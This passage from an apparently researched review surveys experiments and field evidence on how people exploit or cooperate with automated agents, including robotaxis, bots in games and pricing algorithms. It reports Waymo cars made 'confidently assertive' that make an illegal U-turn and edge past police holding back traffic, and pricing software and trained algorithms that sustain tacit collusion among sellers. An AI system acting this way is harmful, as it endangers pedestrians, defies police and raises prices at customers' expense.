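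Always being generous may be a poor way to win cooperation. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, participants exchanged messages with a new partner in each of ten rounds and knew whether that partner was a machine. They cooperated with agents designed to be fair about as often as with people, but less often with agents that always cooperated. The evidence is mixed, because in the repeated game with messages described earlier, the most common strategy towards an AI was to cooperate unconditionally.

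### Japan and the United States

How people treat machines may also vary by country. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) had 600 people in Japan play the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma, and compared them with the 604 Americans who had played the same games in the earlier experiments.

| Cooperated | With a human | With an AI |
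|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player, United States | 75% | 34% |
| Trust, second player, Japan | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, United States | 49% | 36% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, Japan | 41% | 42% |

In the trust game, the odds that a second player cooperated with an AI were 0.17 times the odds of cooperating with a human in the United States, and 0.65 times in Japan. Karpus and colleagues conclude that people in Japan do not exploit machines, but this is a stronger claim than their data support, because the 95 per cent interval for the Japanese ratio runs from 0.33 to 1.28, which includes both no effect and a fairly large one. The difference between the countries is better established, since the Japanese ratio was 3.9 times the American one, with an interval from 1.5 to 10.6.

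People who had exploited a cooperative AI also felt guiltier in Japan than in the United States, with average ratings of 2.5 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6. Japanese participants were less happy about their winnings, too. If these attitudes carry over to the road, a robotaxi that yields readily might be exploited less in Tokyo than in Phoenix, but the experiments did not test people who were driving or in a hurry.

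### Evidence from the street

The clearest records of people deliberately obstructing automated agents come from studies of ordinary cars disguised as driverless ones. For *Defense Against the Dark Cars*, Moore, Currano and colleagues (2020) fitted cars with fake laser sensors and "Driverless Vehicle" stickers, and hid the driver in a car-seat costume. Over four years and five studies in three countries, they observed ten cases of "griefing", a term from online gaming for deliberately harassing other players. The cases ranged from playful to aggressive. They are good evidence that some people grief cars they think are driverless, because the researchers filmed the encounters and confirmed in interviews that pedestrians generally believed the disguise. But ten cases can't show how common griefing is without a count of the pedestrians who behaved normally.

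Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2025), in *It's just another car driving*, interviewed 52 people who regularly encountered driverless cars in American cities. Ten mentioned people taking advantage of the cars, for example by cutting them off or stepping out in front of them. One described waiting until the last second to step off the kerb and make the car stop. Another used to cycle more and more slowly in front of Cruise's driverless cars until the cars stopped.

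More interviewees described being cautious than taking advantage. Nineteen mentioned being more careful around AVs, and 17 mentioned waiting for them to pass. Taking advantage was associated with trust in the cars and caution with distrust, as the crossing game would predict. However, these figures count people who mentioned a behavior, so someone who cut off a robotaxi once counts the same as someone who does it daily. At least seven participants came from an online forum about self-driving cars, so the group probably knew more about them than most residents do.

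Some drivers say they exploit self-driving cars. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos* describes a TikTok video in which a driver says she goes first at stop signs, even when it isn't her turn, because she knows the Waymo will stop. This is one person's account, and other Austin residents in the article say Waymo's cars have become more aggressive. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) cites a video analysis by Madigan and colleagues (2019) to support the claim that pedestrians quickly learn they can push in front of vehicles that always stop.

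Attacks on the cars are a separate problem, since the attackers aren't trying to save time. Police in Chandler, Arizona, recorded more than 20 incidents in which people threw rocks at Waymo's cars, punctured a tyre or, in one case, pointed a gun, according to Phoenix New Times' *Top 12 Ways People Could Prank a Fully Driverless Vehicle*. Because the cars stop for everyone, they also stop for attackers. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that vandalism of a Waymo left its passenger helpless and in serious danger.

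Nobody appears to have published how often people deliberately exploit automated agents per encounter. The closest thing to a large sample is the thousands of cut-ins in Waymo's recordings, but these don't show what the drivers intended. Robotaxi companies could estimate the rate by using their cars' cameras to count how often people go out of turn at a four-way stop. They would need the same count for human-driven cars at the same junctions, because people also go out of turn around human drivers.

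### More assertive driving

One defence is for the car to take its turn before someone else does. A Waymo product manager told Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, that the company has been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". The manager said that cars that are too passive disrupt traffic, and that Waymo needed the change to expand in San Francisco. At one four-way stop, a Waymo moved off with the car beside it instead of waiting for its own turn. The cars will also cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck. A regular passenger who used to avoid taking Waymos downtown now finds that they drive there as well as an Uber driver.

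This can work on other drivers because, as in the game of chicken, their only good response to a car that is already moving is to yield. It is less effective against a pedestrian who has already stepped out, since the car will still brake.

Pedestrians and other road users bear some of the consequences. A man in San Francisco told Bindley that a Waymo started accelerating as soon as he had walked past the front of it on a crossing. Police in San Bruno stopped another Waymo for an illegal U-turn. *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars* (Potter, 2026) describes an incident on 6 November 2026, when highway police were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 while they cleared debris. A Waymo edged towards an opening beside the police cars, and the officers closed the gap.

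It isn't clear whether assertive driving has made Waymo's cars less safe. The company reported that its cars had 91 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers, but that figure includes the years when they drove more cautiously. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a CNN investigation that found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. Close calls can also happen because a car detects someone late, so assertive driving may not have caused these.

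### Creeping forward and yielding at random

A car can also creep towards a pedestrian or another car to suggest that it is about to go. This is safer than driving off, because the car can still stop. But if it always stops in the end, people who have learned this can ignore the bluff. Creeping then deters them only if the discomfort of having a car so close outweighs the seconds they would save by not waiting. That discomfort also affects people who have every right to be on the crossing, including children and anyone who walks slowly.

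Soni and Fox tested a car that yields at random. Their software divides each path into small boxes and treats the approach as a series of games of chicken. Every half second, the car chooses between full and half speed. In the model's equilibrium, each side is unlikely to slow down at first and becomes more likely to as they get closer. When one slows and the other doesn't, the faster one goes first. There is always a small chance that neither slows in time, which makes the threat of a collision believable.

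Twenty-seven people each made 20 crossings in front of a one-seat vehicle that moved at no more than 0.2 metres a second, about a seventh of normal walking speed. Pedestrians had to put one foot on every tile, to slow them down as well. A person riding in the vehicle could stop it at any moment. Pedestrians went first in 57 per cent of the 572 contested situations. This figure is weak evidence of who would go first on a street, because the experimenter started the vehicle closer after a pedestrian had gone first and further away after the vehicle had, which pushes the result towards 50 per cent. The experiment also didn't include a vehicle that always yielded, so it doesn't show that random yielding gets a car through faster.

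The pedestrians' behaviour fitted the model best if they considered meeting the vehicle at the crossing point only as bad as losing three seconds. The vehicle's software had assumed 100 seconds. Nobody would consider a real collision so minor, and Soni and Fox suggest that participants were partly avoiding the discomfort of being close to the vehicle. The participants also knew that an operator would stop the vehicle to prevent a collision. The operator had to make an emergency stop in three crossings, and the participants involved said afterwards that they had been testing the operator on purpose and would have been less aggressive without this safeguard.

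A car that randomly chose whether to yield at normal speeds would run a real risk of hitting someone. It could limit the randomness to moments when it still has room to brake, but people who knew about this limit could keep walking.

### Penalties, street design and disguise

Robotaxis already carry cameras, which could provide evidence for fining people who take advantage of the cars. Drivers would be the easiest to fine because their cars have number plates. Identifying pedestrians would probably require face recognition, and every robotaxi would become a police camera. Pedestrians also can't be fined for crossing where the law gives them priority, which is often where the car has to stop.

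Cities could instead keep people and cars apart. Millard-Ball describes removing crossings, fencing pavements and enforcing jaywalking laws more strictly, which would keep cars moving but make pedestrians walk further. Alternatively, cities could give busy streets to pedestrians and have cars drop passengers at the edge of the district to walk the rest of the way. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* adds a third possibility from Millard-Ball's work, that people keep driving themselves because pedestrians still make way for human drivers.

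New priority rules could also depend on how many people each side would delay. The University of Sydney (2024) describes research on programming AVs to weigh the burdens they place on others. A driverless delivery van might then yield to a pedestrian, while a pedestrian would be expected to wait for a full driverless bus. Such a rule would be fairer than one that always favours the car or the pedestrian, but the bus would still have to stop for a pedestrian who ignored the rule.

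Making AVs look like other cars would restore pedestrians' doubt about whether a car will yield, without having to frighten them. Suppose human drivers yield 90 per cent of the time, AVs always yield, and pedestrians can't tell them apart. If a fraction *a* of cars are automated, the next car yields with probability 0.9 + 0.1*a*, which reaches 0.999 only when 99 per cent of cars are AVs. The Drive's *pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* mentions Volvo's strategy of leaving its self-driving cars unmarked.

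Today's robotaxis would be hard to disguise, since 50 of the 52 people in Nordhoff's interviews mentioned recognising AVs by their sensors. Disguise can also cancel the safety benefit of careful cars, as in the chicken example, where unmarked robotaxis left the collision rate unchanged. Karpus and colleagues warned in 2021 that if people can't tell whether they are dealing with a person or a machine, they may exploit people more as well.

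### Why the problem may be smaller than it seems

Many people don't take every advantage they could. Even among the Americans in the trust game, about a third shared the money with an AI that couldn't punish them. Millard-Ball also expected some people to let autonomous vehicles through, and told The Register that the cars would be slower in cities but still viable. Waymo's plans for a much larger fleet suggest that the company doesn't see obstruction as a serious problem for its business.

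Some apparent exploitation is people using a right they already had. If pedestrians now wait at crossings where drivers are legally required to stop, an automated car that reliably stops corrects an old unfairness, and its passengers are delayed because it obeys the law. A driver who goes out of turn at a four-way stop, however, has no right to go first.

The crossing game may also exaggerate how confident pedestrians can be. If ten seconds are worth 5 cents, a loss of 1,000 for an injury is only $50. At a more realistic $500,000, stepping out is worthwhile only if the car fails to stop less than once in ten million times. Pedestrians can't know that an AV is that reliable, so a careful person has good reason to wait. But people don't do this calculation before they cross, and those who have seen hundreds of robotaxis stop may treat the risk as zero.

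For now, the low share of AVs also protects robotaxis from pedestrians who would take advantage of them. On a street with one lane in each direction, a pedestrian who steps out in front of a robotaxi still has to cross the other lane, where the next car almost certainly has a human driver. If 5 per cent of cars were automated, the next car in both lanes would be an AV only 0.25 per cent of the time. At 80 per cent, it would be 64 per cent of the time. The fairly small amount of trouble so far is therefore weak evidence of how pedestrians would behave in a city where most cars are AVs.

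Pedestrians' restraint also protects a car less in a crowd. Suppose one pedestrian in 20 is willing to step out in front of a robotaxi. A car that passes ten people on a trip, each waiting alone, has to stop about once every two trips. At a crossing where 20 people are waiting, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one steps out, and once the car has stopped, the others can cross too.

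## Cooperation and pricing in groups of people and machines

When a machine joins a group of people, those who adjust to it may also start treating one another differently. The effect doesn't always grow steadily with the number of machines. Three bots among 20 players can help the whole group solve a puzzle, while pricing software at one petrol station may have no effect until the station's rival adopts it too.

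### Bots that sometimes choose at random

In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, Shirado and Christakis (2017) gave online groups of 20 a colouring puzzle. Each player held one point in a network and chose green, orange or purple. The group had five minutes to reach a state where no two linked players had the same colour, and everyone's pay depended on how quickly that happened. Players could see only the colours of the people they were linked to.

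Groups can get stuck even when everyone plays sensibly. Suppose two linked players are both green, and each also has an orange neighbour and a purple one. Neither can avoid a clash by changing colour, and their other neighbours see no clash, so they have no reason to change and the group stays stuck until someone makes a choice that looks like a mistake.

In some groups, the researchers replaced three of the 20 people with bots. Every 1.5 seconds, each bot picked the colour that caused it the fewest clashes, but some bots chose at random 10 or 30 per cent of the time. The researchers placed the bots at the best-connected points in the network, the least-connected points, or random points.

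Of the 30 groups made up only of people, 20 solved the puzzle, and the median time was 232 seconds. When groups included three well-connected bots that chose at random 10 per cent of the time, 17 of 20 solved it and the median fell to 103 seconds. None of the other eight combinations of bot randomness and position differed significantly from people alone. One significant result among nine comparisons (p = 0.015) is weaker evidence than the same result from a single comparison, although the conditions also differed significantly when tested together (p = 0.024).

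The bots also changed how people played with one another. Well-connected bots that never chose at random made people less willing to experiment, so clashes that nobody could fix lasted longer. Bots that chose at random 30 per cent of the time unsettled the whole network. When bots chose at random 10 per cent of the time, well-connected people experimented more and poorly connected people less, which cleared up clashes even between people who had no link to a bot. The bots helped most in networks with few possible solutions. Players grew less satisfied with their neighbours the more random the bots were.

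Every group with bots had three, so the experiment can't show what one bot or six would do. Three bots can help a lot or not at all, depending on how they behave and where they are. *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020) found in a later experiment that even a single simple bot could raise cooperation by changing who was linked to whom.

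### Driving aids and taking turns

Two people who play chicken repeatedly can avoid crashing by taking turns going first. With the payoffs used earlier, 5 for going first and 1 for giving way, each averages 3. This works only if each expects the other to give way in return.

Yasseri and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Shirado and colleagues tested whether driving aids affect people's habit of returning each other's concessions. Pairs of people remotely drove robotic vehicles in a repeated coordination task. The researchers varied whether the vehicles helped with braking or steering and whether the two drivers could communicate. They tracked who made concessions from round to round, including after they switched the aids off. The aids affected the habit, and measuring only immediate performance would not have shown this.

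One possible reason is that when a vehicle steers itself out of trouble, nobody needs to give way. If nobody gives way, the drivers have no favour to return and don't learn to take turns. The machine in this experiment is part of each person's own vehicle, not a separate participant. Many ordinary cars already have such aids, so this kind of influence is possible without robotaxis.

### Telling people that their partner is a machine

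In the repeated prisoner's dilemma described in the first section, participants cooperated more with bots than with humans until they learned that their partners were bots. *Behavioural evidence for a transparency-efficiency tradeoff in human-machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) adds that participants continued to cooperate less with bots even after the bots had behaved cooperatively for some time.

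Openness therefore has a drawback. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human-Machine Interactions* gives the example of help desks, where bots might assist people faster if they could pass as human. The researchers leave it to society to decide when transparency matters more than efficiency.

Disclosing that some players are bots does more harm in some tasks than in others. Shirado and Christakis repeated the colouring game with 340 people who knew about the bots, and the groups solved it about as fast as groups that didn't know. All the players in that game want the same outcome, so nobody can gain by failing to cooperate with a bot. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting always earns a player more, and people refrain partly out of a sense of obligation, which they feel less strongly towards a machine. Disclosure probably does the most harm where cooperation depends on that sense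 of obligation. The bots that changed people's links also remained effective when people knew they were bots, perhaps because they acted on the connections between people and didn't depend on being treated well themselves.

### When people copy one another

Evolutionary models describe how habits form in a population over much longer periods than the minutes an experiment lasts. In these models, people tend to copy players who do well, while a fixed number of machines never change their behaviour.

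In a simple version, players meet at random and play the prisoner's dilemma once, with the payoffs used earlier. If a fraction *x* of all players cooperate, cooperating earns 3*x* on average and defecting earns 5*x* + (1 − *x*), or 1 + 4*x*. Defecting always earns more, and the difference of 1 + *x* grows with every machine that cooperates unconditionally. If people copy only players who earn more than they do, all the people end up defecting. Ten such machines in a group of 100 then earn only 0.3 on average and raise the defectors' average payoff from 1 to 1.4, without getting anyone else to cooperate.

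Real people don't copy so precisely. They may imitate a friend, or misjudge who is doing well. Let *r* be how often people copy a player who earns less, relative to how often they copy one who earns more. With *M* machines, *P* people who cooperate and *D* people who defect, the number of defectors who start cooperating each round is proportional to *rD*(*M* + *P*). The number of cooperating people who start defecting is proportional to *DP*. The two balance when

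*P* = *rM* / (1 − *r*)

or when everyone cooperates, if the formula gives more people than there are. The table shows how many people cooperate in a group of 100.

| Value of *r* | 5 machines | 10 machines | 20 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 40 | 80 (all) |
| 0.9 | 45 | 90 (all) | 80 (all) |

Without machines, cooperation dies out whenever *r* is below 1. Machines sustain it because they never switch to defection, so people always have a cooperator to copy. In this model, the number of people cooperating grows in proportion to the number of machines, by four people per machine when *r* is 0.8, until everyone cooperates. The "intensity of selection" is how strongly copying favours higher payoffs, so a lower *r* means stronger selection. Han and colleagues also cite experiments with repeated dilemmas, in which players who always cooperated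 stabilised cooperation among more selfish people.

Machines can also be selective and cooperate only with players who have a record of cooperating. A defector then gets 1 from a machine instead of 5. Let *m* be the share of machines and *p* the share of people who cooperate with everyone. Cooperating now earns 3(*m* + *p*), and defecting earns 1 + 4*p*. The first person to cooperate gains by it only if machines make up more than a third of the group, so adding machines below that share has no effect. Cooperation spreads to everyone only if machines make up more than half of the group.

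That threshold disappears if the people who cooperate are selective too. They earn 3 with machines and with each other, and 1 with defectors, while a defector earns 1 from everybody. With even one machine present, a defector gains by switching, and each person who switches increases the gain for the next. Han and colleagues report a similar result from models with reputations, in which selective machines can trigger large-scale cooperation. This requires accurate records, and refusing to cooperate with a defector must not harm a player's reputation.

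### Simulated people who dislike losses

In these models people care only about their average payoff. *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) instead gives its simulated humans preferences from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people make risky choices. A gain of *g* is worth *g*^0.88 to them, while a loss of the same size counts 2.25 times as much. An even chance of winning $20 or losing $10 is therefore unattractive to them, although it is worth $5 on average. They also judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. In the model, this point moves with their own past payoffs, their opponent's payoffs, or what they expect to earn.

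Waldner and colleagues paired three kinds of agent in seven two-player games. The "AI" learned by trial and error to maximise its average payoff. The "learning human" also learned by trial and error but disliked losses. The "aware human" knew the payoffs from the start and assumed its opponent would make the best reply to whatever it did.

The AI had no clear overall advantage. In several versions of chicken, the learning human did as well as the AI or better, but did badly in a game where the players want to meet but prefer different places. In the one-off stag hunt, where both players do best by trusting each other, two AIs settled on the safe but less profitable choice, while an AI paired with a learning human reached the better outcome under two of the three kinds of reference point.

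Stubbornness mattered more than dislike of losses. The aware human did well in chicken against both kinds of learner because it never gave way, so they did. But two aware humans crashed every time because each assumed the other would yield, and two cars using the 2016 planner would crash for the same reason. No real people took part and each game had only two players, so these results suggest what to look for in a mixed group but do not show what people would do.

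### German petrol stations

Petrol prices in Germany offer a test outside the laboratory. Pricing software for petrol stations became widely available there in 2017. Stations must disclose their prices, so the software can track every price change a rival makes. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied what happened to margins, the difference between a station's price and its costs.

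Nobody outside the industry knew which stations had adopted the software, so the researchers had to infer it. Two of them describe the method in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023). They looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its prices each day, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how strongly it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures shifted within four weeks. About a fifth of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

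Stations that adopt the software early may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins. The researchers therefore relied on differences in adoption between brands, reasoning that a brand's head office may help its stations pay for the software. This approach could still mislead if some brands changed their pricing in other ways at the same time.

By this method, Assad and colleagues found that adoption raised margins by roughly 15 per cent on average, but not at stations without local competitors. If the software had only been predicting demand better, those stations should have gained too. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted. Clark and Ershov estimated that increase at almost 40 per cent compared with markets where no station had adopted. An earlier working paper by Assad found an increase of 28 per cent in markets with two stations,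 and no change when only one adopted, so the pattern is better established than the exact size. If the margin were 8 cents a litre, a 40 per cent increase would be about 3 cents a litre, or €1.60 on a 50-litre tank.

Fast reactions can explain why both stations need the software. Suppose two stations each earn €50 an hour while both charge a high price. If one cuts its price, it earns €90 an hour until the other follows, and then both earn €20 an hour. Over a day, the cut pays only if the rival takes more than about ten hours to respond. When both stations react within minutes, neither has a reason to cut. In markets where every station had adopted the software, stations became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

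Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices high in this way without an agreement. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the fuel brands or the software companies.

### One algorithm among human sellers

The software's makers keep its workings secret, so researchers can't tell from the petrol data what it was doing. In laboratory markets, researchers know the program's rule and can choose who competes with whom.

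Normann and Sternberg (2021), in *Human-Algorithm Interaction*, ran markets in which three sellers repeatedly chose a high or a low price. If all three chose high, each earned 800 points. If only one chose low, that seller earned 1,440 and the others earned nothing. If all three chose low, each earned 480. In half of the treatments, one of the three sellers was a program. It chose high in the first round, then chose high with a probability equal to the share of its rivals that had chosen high in the previous round. Its profits went to a participant who made no decisions, so undercutting the program still cost a person money.

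The table shows how often sellers chose the high price. It includes the program's choices and excludes the first and last rounds of each game.

| What participants knew | Three people | Two people and the program |
|---|---|---|
| A program might be present | 19% | 34% |
| Whether a program was present | 26% | 28% |

One program therefore raised prices clearly when people were unsure about it. When they knew, the effect was small and not significant. Normann and Sternberg also found no significant difference between informed and uninformed participants. But with 309 people in 16 sessions, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, so it doesn't establish that disclosure is harmless to cooperation in markets. (For customers, of course, less cooperation between sellers is good news.)

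Participants who were unsure whether a program was present put the probability at 58 per cent on average when there was none, and 46 per cent when there was one. In the all-human groups, they seem to have blamed machines for people's failures to coordinate.

The firm with the program earned less than its rivals, which could undercut it when it tried the high price. Each firm would therefore prefer that a competitor adopt such a program first. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) examines whether people choose to let a program set their prices.

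### Adding more algorithms

Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, varied how many of the sellers in a market were algorithms, from none to all. Sellers chose a whole-number price from 0 to 5, and 60 simulated customers bought from the cheapest seller if the price was 4 or less. The competitive price was 1, and a price of 4 maximized the sellers' total profit. The algorithms had been trained with reinforcement learning against each other in simulated markets. The table shows average market prices.

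| Algorithms in the market | Two sellers | Three sellers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.48 | 1.86 |
| One | 2.61 | 1.32 |
| Two | 3.97 | 2.48 |
| Three | – | 2.26 |

With two sellers, the pattern resembles the German one. A single algorithm made no significant difference, and a second raised the price almost to its maximum. With three sellers, the first algorithm seems to have lowered the price (p = 0.07) and the second raised it again. In both markets, multiplying the effect of one algorithm would have given a badly wrong estimate of the effect of more than one.

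The algorithm's rule explains much of this. It charged 4 if all sellers had charged the same price in the previous round, either 4 or 1. Otherwise it charged 1. A person can exploit this by charging 3 whenever the algorithm returns to 4, then 1 in the next round.

| Human seller's average profit per round | Against one algorithm | Against two algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Always charge 4 | 120 | 80 |
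| Alternate between 3 and 1 | 105 | 100 |

Exploiting the rule is more profitable than cooperating when a person faces two algorithms, but not when they face one. Werner estimated that 61 per cent of people facing one algorithm always cooperated, compared with 48 per cent of those facing two. About 29 per cent used the alternating trick in both cases, so many people facing two algorithms missed the more profitable choice. When two people faced one algorithm, they had to act together to either cooperate with it or exploit it. They mostly failed to do so, and the price stayed close to 1.

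With experience, the results of people and machines became more similar in the larger markets. By their third game, groups of three human sellers averaged 2.40, about the same as groups of three algorithms. Pairs of human sellers reached 2.84, still far below the 3.97 of pairs of algorithms.

Normann's single program raised prices among three sellers, while Werner's seems to have lowered them. The programs followed different rules, and Normann's participants had only two prices to choose from, which makes it easier to coordinate. The number of machines in a market therefore doesn't predict prices well unless one also knows what the machines do and how people respond.

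### From fixed bots to agents that learn and talk

Nearly all the bots in these experiments followed a fixed rule while the people around them learned. Even Werner's algorithms stopped learning before they interacted with people, because they learn too slowly for a live market. Many real pricing programs are no more adaptable, so the experiments are a fair guide to part of today's market. In one survey that Werner cites, 27 per cent of third-party pricing tools for online sellers were said to use self-learning algorithms, and 44 per cent used simpler methods such as fixed rules.

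An agent that keeps learning could notice the alternating trick and stop falling for it, but its rivals could also train it. Normann and Sternberg cite work by Kastius and Schlosser in which a simple pricing rule forced a learning algorithm to collude by charging a competitive price until the algorithm moved to a high one. The aware human in Waldner's simulations beat the learners in much the same way. Learning protects an agent from exploitation by a fixed rule only if the agent can also tell when someone is using its learning against it.

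A more sophisticated agent doesn't necessarily cooperate better with people. Werner also tested algorithms with more complicated rules that people couldn't exploit. Against two of these, the best reply was to keep the price at 4, yet prices were lower than with the simple rule, apparently because people couldn't work out how the algorithms would respond. An agent built on a language model could remove that difficulty by stating its rule in a sentence. This would help everyone in a shared task, but in a market it could help sellers at their customers' expense. Werner notes that communication greatly increases collusion in experiments with human sellers. The effect of communication is limited, however, as the simulated fishery described earlier showed.

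Under competition law, it matters whether firms talk to each other or merely react to each other. Clark and Ershov explain that authorities have concentrated on explicit communication between competitors, so firms that each adopt pricing software independently would break no competition statute in most jurisdictions, even if prices rise as a result. The law is less clear when competitors use the same software, which may draw on data from all of them. In 2022 and 2023, plaintiffs filed more than 20 lawsuits against RealPage, a maker of rent-setting software, alleging that it let landlords coordinate on higher prices. The German data don't show whether neighbouring stations used the same program.

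Clark and Ershov suggest that regulators could test pricing algorithms before companies use them, by simulating a rival's price cut and flagging any algorithm that responds in a way that keeps prices high. This would work well for a program with fixed rules. But a program that keeps learning might pass the test and respond differently later, and a language-model agent might respond differently if its user rewords its instructions. Regulators would have to repeat the test while the agent is in use, with the company's actual instructions.
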